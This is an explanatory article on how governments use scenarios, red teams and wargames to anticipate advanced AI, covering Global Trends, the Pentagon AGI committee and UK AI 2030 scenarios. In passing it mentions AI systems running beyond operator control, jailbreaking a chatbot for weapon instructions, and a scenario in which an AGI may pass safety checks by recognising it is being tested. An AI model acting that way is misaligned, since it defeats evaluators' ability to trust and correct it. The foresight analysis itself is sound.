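# Intelligence and defence methods for anticipating advanced AI: scenarios, red teams and wargames

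## What scenarios, red teams and wargames are

Scenarios, red teams and wargames are methods for thinking through events that have not happened yet. Armed forces and intelligence agencies gave them much of their present form during the Cold War, when they needed to anticipate a nuclear war and had no past cases to reason from. Advanced AI poses a similar difficulty, because a ministry has no precedent to study if it wants to know what follows when AI systems do most of a laboratory's research, or when a rival state gets such systems first. Governments in the United States, Britain and Canada, and research institutes that work with them, have therefore applied these methods to advanced AI.

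A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future. Its writers use it to test plans and usually give it no probability. A red team is a group whose job is to argue against the prevailing view or to act as the adversary. In a wargame, people make decisions in a simulated conflict and face the consequences. Intelligence agencies class several of these methods as structured analytic techniques, which are written, step-by-step procedures for exposing an analyst's assumptions and reducing bias. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*, a standard American collection of such techniques, opens by explaining that analysts need them because foreign affairs are complex, information is incomplete and often ambiguous, and the human mind has limits.

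### Alternative futures analysis

Alternative futures analysis is the practice of building several contrasting scenarios from the factors that seem most important and most uncertain. It suits questions on which no single forecast deserves much trust. The University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies' *Red Team Handbook* (2012), a US Army manual, describes the most common version. The organisers interview experts and officials to settle the "focal issue", the problem the scenarios must address. A group of experts then brainstorms the forces that could affect it and agrees on the two that are most critical and most uncertain, called the critical uncertainties. Each becomes an axis with an extreme at either end, and crossing the axes gives four quadrants. The group writes a story of how the world reached each quadrant. Finally, it names signposts, observable developments that would show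 one of the scenarios becoming more likely.

Suppose a defence ministry wants to plan its use of AI and its defences against it up to 2032. Its experts settle on the pace of progress and on how widely the strongest systems spread.

| | A few companies keep the strongest systems | Anyone can download systems nearly as strong |
|---|---|---|
| AI progress slows | The ministry depends on two or three suppliers, who can raise prices or refuse military uses | Most armies and criminal groups have much the same tools, and skill in using them decides who gains |
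| AI progress speeds up | One company or government may gain a lead that nobody else can close | Dangerous abilities reach many hands before defences are ready |

The ministry can now test its plans in each world. A ten-year contract with one supplier looks reasonable in the top left, gives that supplier enormous leverage in the bottom left, and wastes money in the right-hand column. Fixing flaws in government networks faster helps in all four. As a signpost for the horizontal axis, officials could track the number of months between the release of a leading model and the appearance of a downloadable model that matches it. For the vertical axis, they could track the length of the tasks that AI systems can finish without help.

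The choice of axes determines which risks the scenarios cover. This grid omits loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions and nobody can readily stop them, so a ministry that relied on the grid would have no plan for it. The grid also treats the two factors as independent, although very fast progress might keep the strongest systems in few hands. Morphological analysis reduces the risk of omissions by listing every combination of outcomes across several factors and removing the incoherent ones. However, the list can be long. Five factors with three outcomes each give 243 combinations before any are removed, and someone still has to choose a handful to write up.

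Planners can also reason backwards from an outcome. In "What If?" analysis, as the Army manual calls it, the analyst assumes that an unlikely event has occurred and specifies what must have happened at each stage before it. Futures researchers use the term "backcasting" for working back from a future state to the steps that would lead to it or prevent it. In threatcasting workshops, participants write short stories about future threats and then backcast from them.

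### Red teams

Red teams are for people who may be too sure of what to expect, unlike alternative futures analysis, which is for people who do not know. The simplest form is devil's advocacy. If an agency firmly believes that a rival state cannot train a leading AI model without imported chips, the advocate sets out to prove the opposite, first from evidence the agency already had and set aside, then from new evidence of smuggled chips, computing power rented abroad or cheaper ways of training. The University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies justifies the exercise by pointing to confirmation bias, the habit of settling on a conclusion early and then collecting support for it.

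Team A/Team B analysis takes more labour and requires two competing views that analysts seriously hold. Each team builds the best case for one hypothesis, stating its key assumptions, its evidence and the logic connecting them. The teams then present their cases and rebut each other before a jury of peers, who question both teams and recommend further research or intelligence collection that might resolve the disagreement. Managers can assign analysts to argue for the view they do not hold, which tends to make them more aware of their own mindset.

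In the third form, the red team plays the adversary to counter mirror-imaging, the assumption that a foreign leader will reason as the analyst would. The organisers recruit people who know the leader's language, culture and circumstances, and keep them separate from the ordinary analysis. The team then writes in the first person, for example as advisers telling a head of government whether to sabotage a rival's AI data centre. These papers are meant to provoke, so they carry no caveats and seldom represent a consensus. The Army manual acknowledges that analysts never fully escape their own experience, so even a vivid paper is still a guess by outsiders.

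The term "red team" is used loosely, and a *Skeptic* review of the political scientist Micah Zenko's book *Red Team* lists simulations, vulnerability probes and analyses of alternatives as examples. AI red-teaming, in which testers try to make an AI model misbehave, is a kind of vulnerability probe. For example, a tester might coax a chatbot into giving weapon-making instructions that it is supposed to refuse. If the trick works, other people can usually repeat it and the developer can try to block it. An analytic red team instead challenges a belief, and it may take years to learn whether its argument is right. Success at probing models is therefore no evidence of skill at challenging beliefs, or the reverse. Some studies combine the two, for instance by asking people to play terrorists who plan an attack with a chatbot's help.

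### Wargames and tabletop exercises

A wargame needs opposing sides and a way to determine the results of their decisions. For example, one team might play a hostile state that sends AI agents to break into a power company's network, while another team decides whether to shut part of the network down. Umpires, written rules, dice or a computer model determine how far the attack gets, and the next turn starts from that result. Either side can ruin the other's plan, and the game may reach situations its designers didn't foresee.

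A tabletop exercise is a facilitated discussion of a simulated crisis, usually in a few turns and without formal rules for deciding outcomes. Here the facilitator would announce that the power company has lost control of its network and ask officials what their departments would do. The next development often comes from a prepared script, whatever they answer. Such an exercise is cheap and good at exposing practical gaps, such as two departments that each expect the other to take charge, but it reveals less about how a thinking opponent would respond. RAND, a research institute with long ties to the US military, uses a tabletop format called "The Day After" for crises involving artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any cognitive task a person can.

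Many events called wargames are closer to tabletop exercises. Both usually end in an after-action report, in which the organisers describe what participants did and draw conclusions from it. A game could unfold in many ways, so escalation in one game does not establish how likely escalation would be in the world.

### Where the methods came from

Historians and consultants commonly trace scenario planning to Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND in the 1950s. According to INFORMS's *Herman Kahn at RAND*, his *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) treated nuclear strategy as an application of game theory. He published *Thinking About the Unthinkable* in 1962, after leaving RAND to co-found the Hudson Institute. *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017) follows the technique from thermonuclear defence projects to its use in company planning from the late 1960s.

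The oil company Royal Dutch Shell became the best-known corporate user of scenarios. WikiEducator's *A brief history* credits Pierre Wack, a Shell executive, with developing the approach there. It also gives the popular account that Shell got through the oil crisis of the 1970s because of its scenarios, while many competitors were caught unprepared. Because this account covers one firm and was told afterwards, it can't separate the effect of the scenarios from that of other things Shell did well.

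American intelligence agencies did not foresee the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, and the failure led William Colby, the director of central intelligence, to seek an automatic challenge to consensus views. Drawing on declassified files, Marchio (2023) reports in *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after the Arab-Israeli War of October 1973* that the officials who managed intelligence estimates mostly resisted. Some objected that a person known to be playing a role drifts towards extreme positions and is easy to discount. One asked what a policymaker should do with a contrary view that the agencies had no reason to believe. A compromise in February 1975 would have reserved devil's advocates for papers that were unusually significant, clearly controversial or very costly if wrong. Marchio found no record that Colby acted on it.

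The Team B exercise of 1976 had a separate and more political origin. A panel of presidential advisers believed official estimates understated the progress of Soviet strategic weapons, and it pressed for a "competitive analysis" by outsiders. George H. W. Bush, Colby's successor, agreed. Three outside groups, the B Teams, examined the data behind the official estimate. One covered air defence, one missile accuracy and one Soviet objectives. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Intelligence Report of Team B* (1976), the third group's mandate was to determine "whether a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the official estimates indicated.

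Two years later the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) found that the technical teams had worked well, with real give-and-take. But the committee judged that the outcome of the team on objectives had been "predetermined", because its members came from one segment of opinion. The agencies had made matters worse by sending fairly junior specialists to debate prestigious and articulate outsiders, and details leaked to the press. All three teams worked under the same ground rules, so the difference probably came from who sat on them and how far evidence could settle the question, as a measurement can in a dispute about missile accuracy.

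Alternative analysis got a permanent unit after the attacks of September 2001, when George Tenet, then director of central intelligence, ordered the creation of the CIA Red Cell. He gave the order two days after the attacks by Marchio's account, and one day after according to Clement in *The Early Years of Intel Integration*. The cell was small, drew mainly on CIA analysts, and wrote papers that were meant to provoke thought and did not claim to be authoritative. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Red Team* teaching notes cite one from February 2010 titled "What If Foreigners See the United States as an 'Exporter of Terrorism'?" A 2004 law made alternative analysis a duty of the new director of national intelligence. The Tradecraft Primer, dated March 2009 and made public that May, put the techniques into a common manual. It includes Team A/Team B, although many intelligence officers remember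 the original exercise as a case of politics distorting analysis.

### Foresight and preparation

One way to judge such work is by whether it foresaw events. The usual measure for forecasts with stated probabilities is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not).

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is its outcome. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about seven in ten of the events they give a 70% chance will happen.

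The two can come apart. Imagine ten questions about AI, of which three turn out "yes", and three analysts who answer them all.

| Analyst | Forecasts | Brier score | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 30% on every question | 0.21 | Perfect |
| Discerning | 80% on the three that happen, 10% on the other seven | 0.019 | Imperfect: too timid at both ends |
| Alarmist | 100% on five, including the three that happen, and 0% on the rest | 0.20 | Poor: "certain" events happen 60% of the time |

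The cautious analyst is perfectly calibrated but of little use, because the forecasts give no indication of which events to expect. The alarmist predicted every event that happened but also raised two false alarms at full confidence, which brought the alarmist's score almost level with the cautious analyst's.

Most scenarios cannot be scored for accuracy because they carry no probabilities. It also doesn't prove much if one of four scenarios turns out roughly right, because a grid whose two axes run from one extreme to the other covers nearly everything that could happen. Signposts are easier to score, provided someone attaches a date and a probability to each.

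Many practitioners would reject this test and judge an exercise by whether the people who took part, or who read the result, were better prepared afterwards. The 2021 edition of the US National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends* disclaims prediction and offers its scenarios as help in preparing for a range of futures. NDU Press (2018), the publisher of the US National Defense University, likewise recommends scenarios to loosen the rigid assumptions of senior leaders.

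The same piece of work can meet one standard and fail another. If a ministry reads a scenario about an AI-run attack on the power grid, strengthens the grid and so deters the attack, the scenario failed as a forecast but succeeded as preparation. An accurate warning that everyone ignores succeeds as a forecast but fails as preparation. Preparation is also much harder to measure, because doing so requires knowing what officials would have done without the exercise. When RAND reviewed the use of structured techniques in American intelligence, it noted that the agencies had made little effort to find out whether the techniques improved analysis. Participants' praise is weak evidence, because people can enjoy an exercise and learn from it without changing any plans. A new budget line or a rewritten crisis procedure that officials trace to the exercise would be stronger evidence.

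## The US Global Trends reports and the end of the series

The National Intelligence Council writes assessments for the US government that draw on all the American intelligence agencies. Most of these assessments are secret, but *Global Trends* was a public series, with a new edition about every four years from 1997 to 2021. The council lists seven editions, from *Global Trends 2010* to *Global Trends 2040: A More Contested World*. The year in each title is the one the edition looked ahead to, which was thirteen years away in the first edition and nineteen in the last.

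The National Intelligence Council timed its Global Trends reports to US presidential elections. According to World Politics Review's *How to Read the National Intelligence Council's Latest Global Trends Report*, the council finished writing before it knew who had won and published afterwards, to give the new administration a baseline. The reports avoided explicit policy recommendations.

A small staff wrote the reports, with contributions from many outsiders. Mathew Burrows, a senior official at the council, was the principal author of the 2012 edition and took comments on the draft from meetings in nearly 20 countries. For the 2017 edition, the council spoke to more than 2,500 people in over 35 countries, according to Intelligence Community News' *National Intelligence Council releases Global Trends report*. The Strategic Futures Group, the council's long-range unit, produced the 2021 edition.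 In the National Intelligence Council's *GT2040 Acknowledgements*, the group thanks contractors for running simulations and scenario exercises, RAND and other institutes for commissioned research, and the Princeton scholar John Ikenberry for leading workshops during three years of preparation. It also exchanged ideas with foresight offices abroad, including the British Ministry of Defence's doctrine centre, which publishes a similar series, *Global Strategic Trends*.

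### Five scenarios for 2040

The National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2040* (2021) has three layers, in order of rising uncertainty. The first covers four "structural forces" (demographics, environment, economics and technology), which the council chose partly because it had enough data to project them with reasonable confidence. The second layer, "emerging dynamics", covers how societies, states and the international system respond to those forces, which is harder to foresee because it depends on human choices. The third is a set of five scenarios for 2040.

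The group built the scenarios around three questions: how severe the coming global challenges will be, how states and other actors will engage with the world, and what states will prioritize. These questions served the same purpose as the critical uncertainties in a standard scenario grid, but they are open-ended and don't produce a fixed number of combinations. The group settled on five scenarios. Three assume that rivalry between the United States and China shapes the world, and two assume a shock large enough to make that rivalry secondary.

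| Scenario | What brings it about | AI's part in the story |
|---|---|---|
| Renaissance of Democracies | Shared research in open societies sets off an economic boom, while repression stifles innovation in China and Russia | One of several technologies in which the United States and its allies lead by the mid-2030s |
| A World Adrift | Rich democracies never fully recover from COVID-19 and sink into debt and deadlock | None mentioned |
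| Competitive Coexistence | The United States and China restore trade because each needs the other to prosper | None mentioned, though the two compete for technological dominance |
| Separate Silos | Trade disputes, job losses and security threats lead countries to wall themselves off in blocs | Helps to keep some blocs economically viable, along with energy technology and 3D printing |
| Tragedy and Mobilization | Fisheries and harvests fail in the early 2030s and cause a global famine | None mentioned |

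AI causes none of these five futures, and deleting every reference to it would hardly change their plots. This is because none of the three questions behind them is about technology. A group that had asked how capable AI would become by 2040, or who would control it, would have had to write at least one scenario in which AI was very capable or nobody controlled it.

### What three editions said about AI

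The National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2030* (2012) gave AI no heading of its own. Its technology chapter covered information technology, automation and manufacturing, resources, and health. The council mentioned AI in a passage on "big data", where it hoped AI would help get the right information to the right people without swamping them. It considered how rapidly this would happen, "or even whether", highly uncertain.

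The council made bolder predictions about robotics. It thought engineers could have many of the components of "highly disruptive systems" by 2030, and that robots might eliminate human labour entirely in some factories. Outside industry, it thought the main constraint was technical, because researchers still had to overcome major barriers in robots' intelligence, such as their limited ability to understand their surroundings and cope with the unexpected. It expected robots in hospitals and care homes to perform only specialised tasks.

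The 2012 edition also offered four "alternative worlds", which differed mainly in how well the great powers cooperated, how unequal countries became and how much power passed to groups other than states. In these scenarios, new technologies, chiefly communications networks, drove that shift of power away from states. The council's main worry about technology was that breakthroughs might come too late to raise productivity and relieve the strain of population growth, urbanisation and climate change. Its fears about dangerous technology concerned precision weapons, cyberattacks and bioterrorism by small groups.

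By January 2017, AI appeared in the summary of the National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends: Paradox of Progress*. The report warned that automation and AI threatened to speed up change in whole industries, and it expected rapid technological advances to deepen the divide between winners and losers. It now treated AI as an economic problem as well as a tool. Its three scenarios, called Islands, Orbits and Communities, were organised around volatility rather than AI, and explored it from a national, a regional and a transnational perspective.

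The 2021 edition gave AI several pages. Its *Technology* chapter lists AI as the first of three fields that the National Intelligence Council, after consulting technology leaders, judged likely to transform the world. Other chapters discuss AI's effects on jobs, war and international rules. The council's confidence varied a good deal between claims.

| Subject | Claim in the 2021 edition | Date | Degree of confidence |
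|---|---|---|---|
| Daily life | AI benefits almost every aspect of life, including healthcare, transport, education and farming | By 2040 | "Will" |
| War | Countries that build AI into their armed forces gain strong advantages | None | "Will" |
| Jobs lost or changed | Automation eliminates 9% of existing jobs and radically changes about a third | Within 15 to 20 years | "Could", citing outside studies |
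| Total employment | New technologies create more jobs than they destroy | Within 20 years | "Likely", judging from the past |
| Arms control | States struggle to agree on limits for military AI | None | "May" |
| AGI | A system matches or exceeds human understanding and learning | None | "May"; its emergence and capability are "unclear" |
| Runaway AI | AI becomes a threat to life on a global scale | None | One of several "low-probability, high-impact events" |

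The firmest claims are also the vaguest. In almost any plausible 2040, for example, someone could argue that AI had benefited almost every aspect of life. On the questions that matter most to a planner, such as AGI, the council gave neither a date nor a probability. A timeline in the technology chapter runs from 1970 to 2060 and marks the progress of narrow AI with aircraft autopilots, spam filters and facial recognition. On AGI, it includes only the remark that its emergence and capability are unclear. That view was defensible in March 2021, but a planner can do little with it, and scenarios are meant to address just this kind of uncertainty.

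The National Intelligence Council expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed, perhaps after an initial fall in employment, because earlier waves of technology had done so. A box headed "Could 2040 be jobless?" gives the objection that machines may improve so quickly that they keep taking over new tasks before workers can move into them, and the job losses persist. In this box the council treated the pace of AI progress as an open question with large consequences, but it did not include the question in the scenarios.

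Runaway AI got even less space. The council listed it under "anthropomorphic risks", presumably meaning anthropogenic ones, alongside engineered pandemics, nanotechnology weapons and nuclear war. It called such events difficult to forecast and expensive to prepare for, and recommended identifying the risks and working out responses in advance. It didn't explain how an AI system might run away, or what warning signs a government would see.

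The edition is more useful on military AI, where the council described some of the mechanisms. Wars between states are likely to escalate faster and with less warning, which leaves less time to respond, adds to the pressure to delegate decisions to machines, and raises the risk of miscalculation. Limits on military AI would be hard to negotiate because states define it differently, the same systems have civilian uses, and governments rely on companies, often international ones, to build them. The council thought a crisis might eventually give states a reason to agree.

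The rest is partly excusable, because *Global Trends* had to cover everything from pensions to fisheries and came out more than a year and a half before ChatGPT. The council also had contact with people who took advanced AI seriously. Jason Matheny, who had run the intelligence agencies' research arm and later became head of RAND, was among those who commented on early drafts. But an academic review that the council commissioned before the 2012 edition had already found that the first four editions tended to underestimate rates of change. The reviewers recommended more attention to crises and sudden breaks, and more wargames and simulations. The 2021 scenarios do contain sudden breaks in trade and the food supply, but the pages on AI mostly describe a steady spread of useful tools.

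### The closure in August 2025

The edition due in 2025 never appeared. It would have been the first since ChatGPT's release, and so the council's first chance to revise these views in public. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence under President Trump, abolished the Strategic Futures Group and the External Research Council, a body of outside advisers. Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* reports that she told employees in a letter that both had served to inject "partisan priorities" into intelligence work. The closures were part of a larger reduction at her office, the ODNI, which had nearly 2,000 employees when she took over in February and expected to end up with about 1,300.

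ODNI's *Fact Sheet* on the reorganisation gives the official case. Gabbard's team had reviewed a draft of the 2025 edition and concluded that it violated professional tradecraft standards, which are analysts' rules on evidence, uncertainty and objectivity. The office claimed that the authors were promoting a political agenda at odds with all of the president's national security priorities, and blamed a "deep state" within the intelligence agencies for using the group in this way.

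Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, rejected the charge. Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*, drawing on New York Times reporting, quotes him calling the attack on the staff's professionalism "basically offensive and wrong". He also argued that without the assessment the country might be unprepared for threats such as climate change. Other former officials told the Times that the draft's treatment of climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels.

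ODNI's statement combines two accusations, that the draft's tradecraft was poor and that its conclusions conflicted with the president's priorities. A reader could check the first by comparing the draft's claims with its evidence. As for the second, a careful twenty-year assessment may well conflict with the priorities of a four-year administration, and an analyst who makes sure that it doesn't also breaks analytic standards. Gabbard's supporters could reply that honest mistakes would not all point the same way, so a draft that opposed every one of the president's priorities looks slanted. Settling the matter would require the draft, or at least some examples of what was wrong with it, and the fact sheet contains none.

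The 2021 edition suggests why the genre is open to the charge. The environment was one of its four structural forces. In its most hopeful climate story, Green parties sweep elections in several European countries, and the European Union and China lead the world's response while the United States joins slowly. A sceptical reader could take this for the authors' own politics, and there are no data from 2040 to refute that reading. But the council prepared that edition largely during Trump's first term, and the group survived. The subject matter alone therefore doesn't explain the closure, which also depended heavily on who was in charge.

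The timing of the reports also made the series vulnerable. An edition meant for a new president has to be written by people who served the last one, and it arrives when the new team is most suspicious of what it has inherited. This worked as long as each administration accepted the council as neutral. When one no longer did, the group had little protection, because it belonged to an office whose director could close it. The Team B exercise of 1976, despite its faults, left two sets of arguments to compare, whereas in 2025 the government ended the work. Analysts in other agencies may conclude that it is safer to avoid long-range subjects on which the administration has strong views, which now include AI.

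The practical loss to the government is difficult to judge. Straight Arrow News credits the series with informing planning for decades but doesn't identify a decision that an edition changed. The review before the 2012 edition looked for blind spots, biases and strengths in the texts, which doesn't show whether anyone had acted on them. The series did have readers, and it gave officials and outsiders a common document to argue over. Reviving it would be slow, since a future administration would have to recruit a new team and repeat months of research and consultation.

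### The Pentagon's committee on advanced AI

Four months after the closure, Congress gave the Pentagon part of the same job, limited to AI. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), part of the annual defence act that became law on 18 December 2025, ordered the Secretary of Defense to set up the committee by 1 April 2026. The Deputy Secretary of Defense is to chair it jointly with the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The other members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services, the under secretaries for acquisition, research and intelligence, the comptroller and the chief AI officer.

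The committee has to meet at least once every three months, and the law gives it six tasks:

- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI systems more advanced than any that exist, up to and including AGI
- analyse where AI models and the technologies behind them are heading, over several time horizons
- assess what adversaries may do with AI, including any attempt to build AGI
- work out how advanced AI in the Pentagon's networks would affect future commanders
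- develop a strategy for adopting and overseeing it, with ways for people to override the systems and an estimate of the money and staff required
- study the threat from adversaries' use of advanced AI and propose defences

The Deputy Secretary must report the findings to the defence committees of Congress by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part. The section lapses at the end of 2027.

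The steering committee's membership is nearly the opposite of that of the Strategic Futures Group, which produced *Global Trends*. That group had time to think and wide contacts but controlled no budgets or forces. The committee consists of people who run them, so a conclusion they accept can become a programme. But they are also extremely busy, and some of them are responsible for the AI projects whose risks they are supposed to assess. The law reserves no seats for independent experts, although the Secretary may add representatives of innovation centres. It requires analysis of a "forecasted trajectory" but does not specify a method, and it mentions neither scenarios nor wargames.

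It also leaves AGI undefined. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, notes that an earlier version of the bill defined it as AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks. DefenseScoop's report on the final text, *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence*, borrowed a definition from IBM that requires a machine to match people at any task. A committee that adopts IBM's stricter definition can treat AGI as distant for as long as people still do something better, even if AI has already taken over most of the work that matters to an army.

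Kraus doubts that the act's more cautious provisions will be applied in the spirit Congress intended. The Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy holds that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what its operators intend. It also calls for officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war. Kraus makes the point about a different section of the act, on testing AI systems, but the steering committee's members work under the same strategy. Their report could satisfy every clause of Section 1535 and still devote much more space to adopting advanced AI than to losing control of it.

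*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026) is more specific about method. Harrigan, a congressman from North Carolina, offered it in June 2026 for the next defence act. It calls for an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" under the Pentagon's chief AI officer. The office would have to run classified and unclassified scenario exercises, wargames and tabletop exercises on how AGI might cause a crisis, upset existing military plans or open up opportunities. The amendment defines AGI as performance at or above the level of human experts across a wide variety of domains, including cyberattack, persuasion, research and self-improvement. This definition is easier to test for than either of the others, because an official can check the listed abilities one at a time.

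Under the amendment, officials would write plans for the crises they had played through in the exercises, including how to coordinate with AI developers and the companies that supply computing power. They would then look for gaps in the Pentagon's legal authority, staff and relationships that would prevent it from carrying out those plans. Within a year of enactment, the office would also have to produce a plan for working its findings into military contingency plans, and it would report every year against measurable benchmarks. An amendment offered to the Rules Committee is far from being law, and many never reach a vote. If this one passed, its reporting rules would let Congress ask which plans had changed because of an exercise, which nobody had to report for *Global Trends*.

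## The UK government's AI scenarios for 2030

The British government has produced two sets of scenarios centred on AI, whereas *Global Trends* treated AI as a secondary factor in futures about great-power rivalry. Both sets come from the Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which works under the government's chief scientific adviser and helps departments think about the long term.

The office wrote its first set of scenarios quickly in 2023, before Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit that November. DSIT's *Frontier AI* (2023), a discussion paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, came out on 25 October to inform the summit. An annex to it, the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI* (2023), contained short versions of the five scenarios. The full account, GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), is dated January 2024, but the government did not release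 it until 28 April 2025. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), published on 15 June 2026, is a complete rewrite that the office produced with DSIT and the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models.

Officials wrote both sets of scenarios with considerable outside help. Contributors in 2023 included the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which prepares assessments for ministers, the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, and the Ministry of Defence. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also took part or gave advice, as did a researcher at the AI company Anthropic and a number of academics. In 2026 thirteen departments and other government bodies contributed to the workshops, and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind was among the outside experts. AI companies therefore helped to shape the scenarios that officials would use to test policies towards them. The UK government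 was aware of this problem, and noted in the summit annex that many experts who expect AGI soon have a commercial interest in it.

### From 32 combinations to five

GO-Science combined ordinary scenario workshops with morphological analysis. It used desk research and workshops to list 27 uncertainties, such as whether people will be able to interpret AI models and how much global conflict there will be. It then grouped these into five critical uncertainties and described two extreme but plausible outcomes for each.

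| Critical uncertainty | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI improves gradually and responds to requests under human supervision | An early form of AGI acts without human input, sets its own goals and improves itself |
| Access | Big technology companies own the systems and control who uses them | Start-ups and open-source developers spread them widely |
| Safety | Safety work lags behind, and critical services rely on AI anyway | Safeguards keep pace, and people can interpret the models |
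| Use | Businesses offer few attractive AI products and the public is wary | People and businesses use AI in many daily activities |
| Global cooperation | Countries withhold resources, regulate differently and fight more | Countries share resources, align their rules and fight less |

Taking one extreme from each of the five axes gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 possible worlds. The office then checked whether each pair of extremes from different axes was coherent. There are 40 such pairs, because each of the ten extremes can be paired with eight others, and each pair is counted once. Ruling out a pair removes eight worlds, since the other three axes can still vary. If the experts had decided, for example, that people would never make heavy use of unsafe AI, the office would have dropped all eight worlds with low safety and high use.

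These checks left 13 worlds. Experts voted on them to help the office choose five that were "sufficiently diverse and interesting". More than 70 experts contributed to the project, though some may not have voted. The office then wrote a full narrative for each world and replaced the crude extremes with scores from 1 to 5.

This procedure is easier to follow than the one behind *Global Trends 2040*, but readers still cannot see the most important judgements. In its account of the method, GO-Science does not list the 19 worlds it dropped or explain why it dropped each one. The vote also selected worlds for interest rather than likelihood.

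### The 2023 set

GO-Science gave the five scenarios these scores, with 5 at the high end of each axis.

| Scenario | Capability | Use | Access | Safety | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| AI "Wild West" | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

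In Unpredictable Advanced AI, a chip shortage pushes open-source developers towards systems that need less computing power. Late in the decade they combine several narrow systems into highly capable agents and release them. The big laboratories catch up within weeks, but by then attackers have the agents too. By 2030 intelligence services know of terrorist groups using them to develop biological weapons, and scientists have used them to develop new vaccines.

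In AI Disrupts the Workforce, AI systems do what their operators want. A few technology companies sell narrow but effective AI, including robots and driverless vehicles, and the harm comes from unemployment and public anger about it. In AI "Wild West", the technology is weaker, and its variety causes the problems. Criminals clone voices and faces for fraud, authoritarian states sell AI products that may spy on their users, and the police cannot keep up.

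In "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge", a large company launches a system it calls AGI. The system passes the agreed safety checks, but evaluators cannot tell whether it is well behaved or has recognised that it is being tested, and the scenario ends before anyone finds out. "AI Disappoints" begins with an investment bust in 2025, after accuracy problems delay several prominent products. Investors turn to fusion energy and quantum computing, and most of the public loses interest.

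The scores link safety to controlled access, an assumption the office does not spell out. Both worlds with open access score 1 or 2 on safety, and all three with controlled access score 4 or 5. A department that relied on this set would not have considered safe AI that was freely available or unsafe AI that was tightly controlled. Cooperation never scores above 3, although half of the original 32 worlds had high cooperation.

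### The 2026 rewrite

By 2026 GO-Science thought circumstances had changed too much for small corrections to the scenarios. It cites measurements by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, of the longest software tasks that leading models could complete about half the time. The limit rose from tasks that take a person about four minutes in March 2024 to tasks that take twelve hours by February 2026. GO-Science also cites the rise of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and a US government policy less focused on safety.

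It broadly kept the five critical uncertainties and added a sixth, labour displacement, which reviewers wanted to separate from AI use. Widespread use can help workers or replace them, and the old axis didn't clearly distinguish between the two. Six axes with two extremes each would give 64 combinations, but the office doesn't describe another round of elimination and voting to narrow them down. It sorted its scenarios by the pace of AI progress instead. Progress slows in Slow Burn and Open Frontier, continues in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, and accelerates sharply in Take-Off.

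| Scenario | Closest 2023 scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | AI Disappoints | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | AI "Wild West" | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | None | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | AI Disrupts the Workforce | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
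| Take-Off | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

An annex compares the two sets of scenarios and explains the main changes. AI Disappoints became Slow Burn because GO-Science now thought AI was unlikely to disappoint conclusively, since companies would find new ways to build products from existing models even if research stalled. The annex gives Slow Burn an access score of 2, but the narrative gives it 3. AI "Wild West" became Open Frontier, with more about the benefits of open models. GO-Science cut that scenario's capability score from 3 to 1 so that it would represent a slowdown.

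Augmented Growth is the new, more hopeful scenario. AI can do most of what a remote office worker does, but law, custom and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks. Firms use AI to produce more with roughly the same staff, and real wages rise. Early accidents have frightened allied governments into agreeing safety standards. But many workers lose skills and cannot cope when the systems fail, and governments suspect one another of cheating on the standards.

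AI has the same abilities in Transformation Economy, but most firms use it to replace people. Only half of those who lose their jobs find new ones, and two American companies collect much of the profit. British consumers have less to spend, which wipes out most of the growth that higher productivity would otherwise have brought. Both scenarios score 3 on capability and 4 or 5 on adoption, but a Treasury official would plan very differently for each, so labour displacement deserved its own axis.

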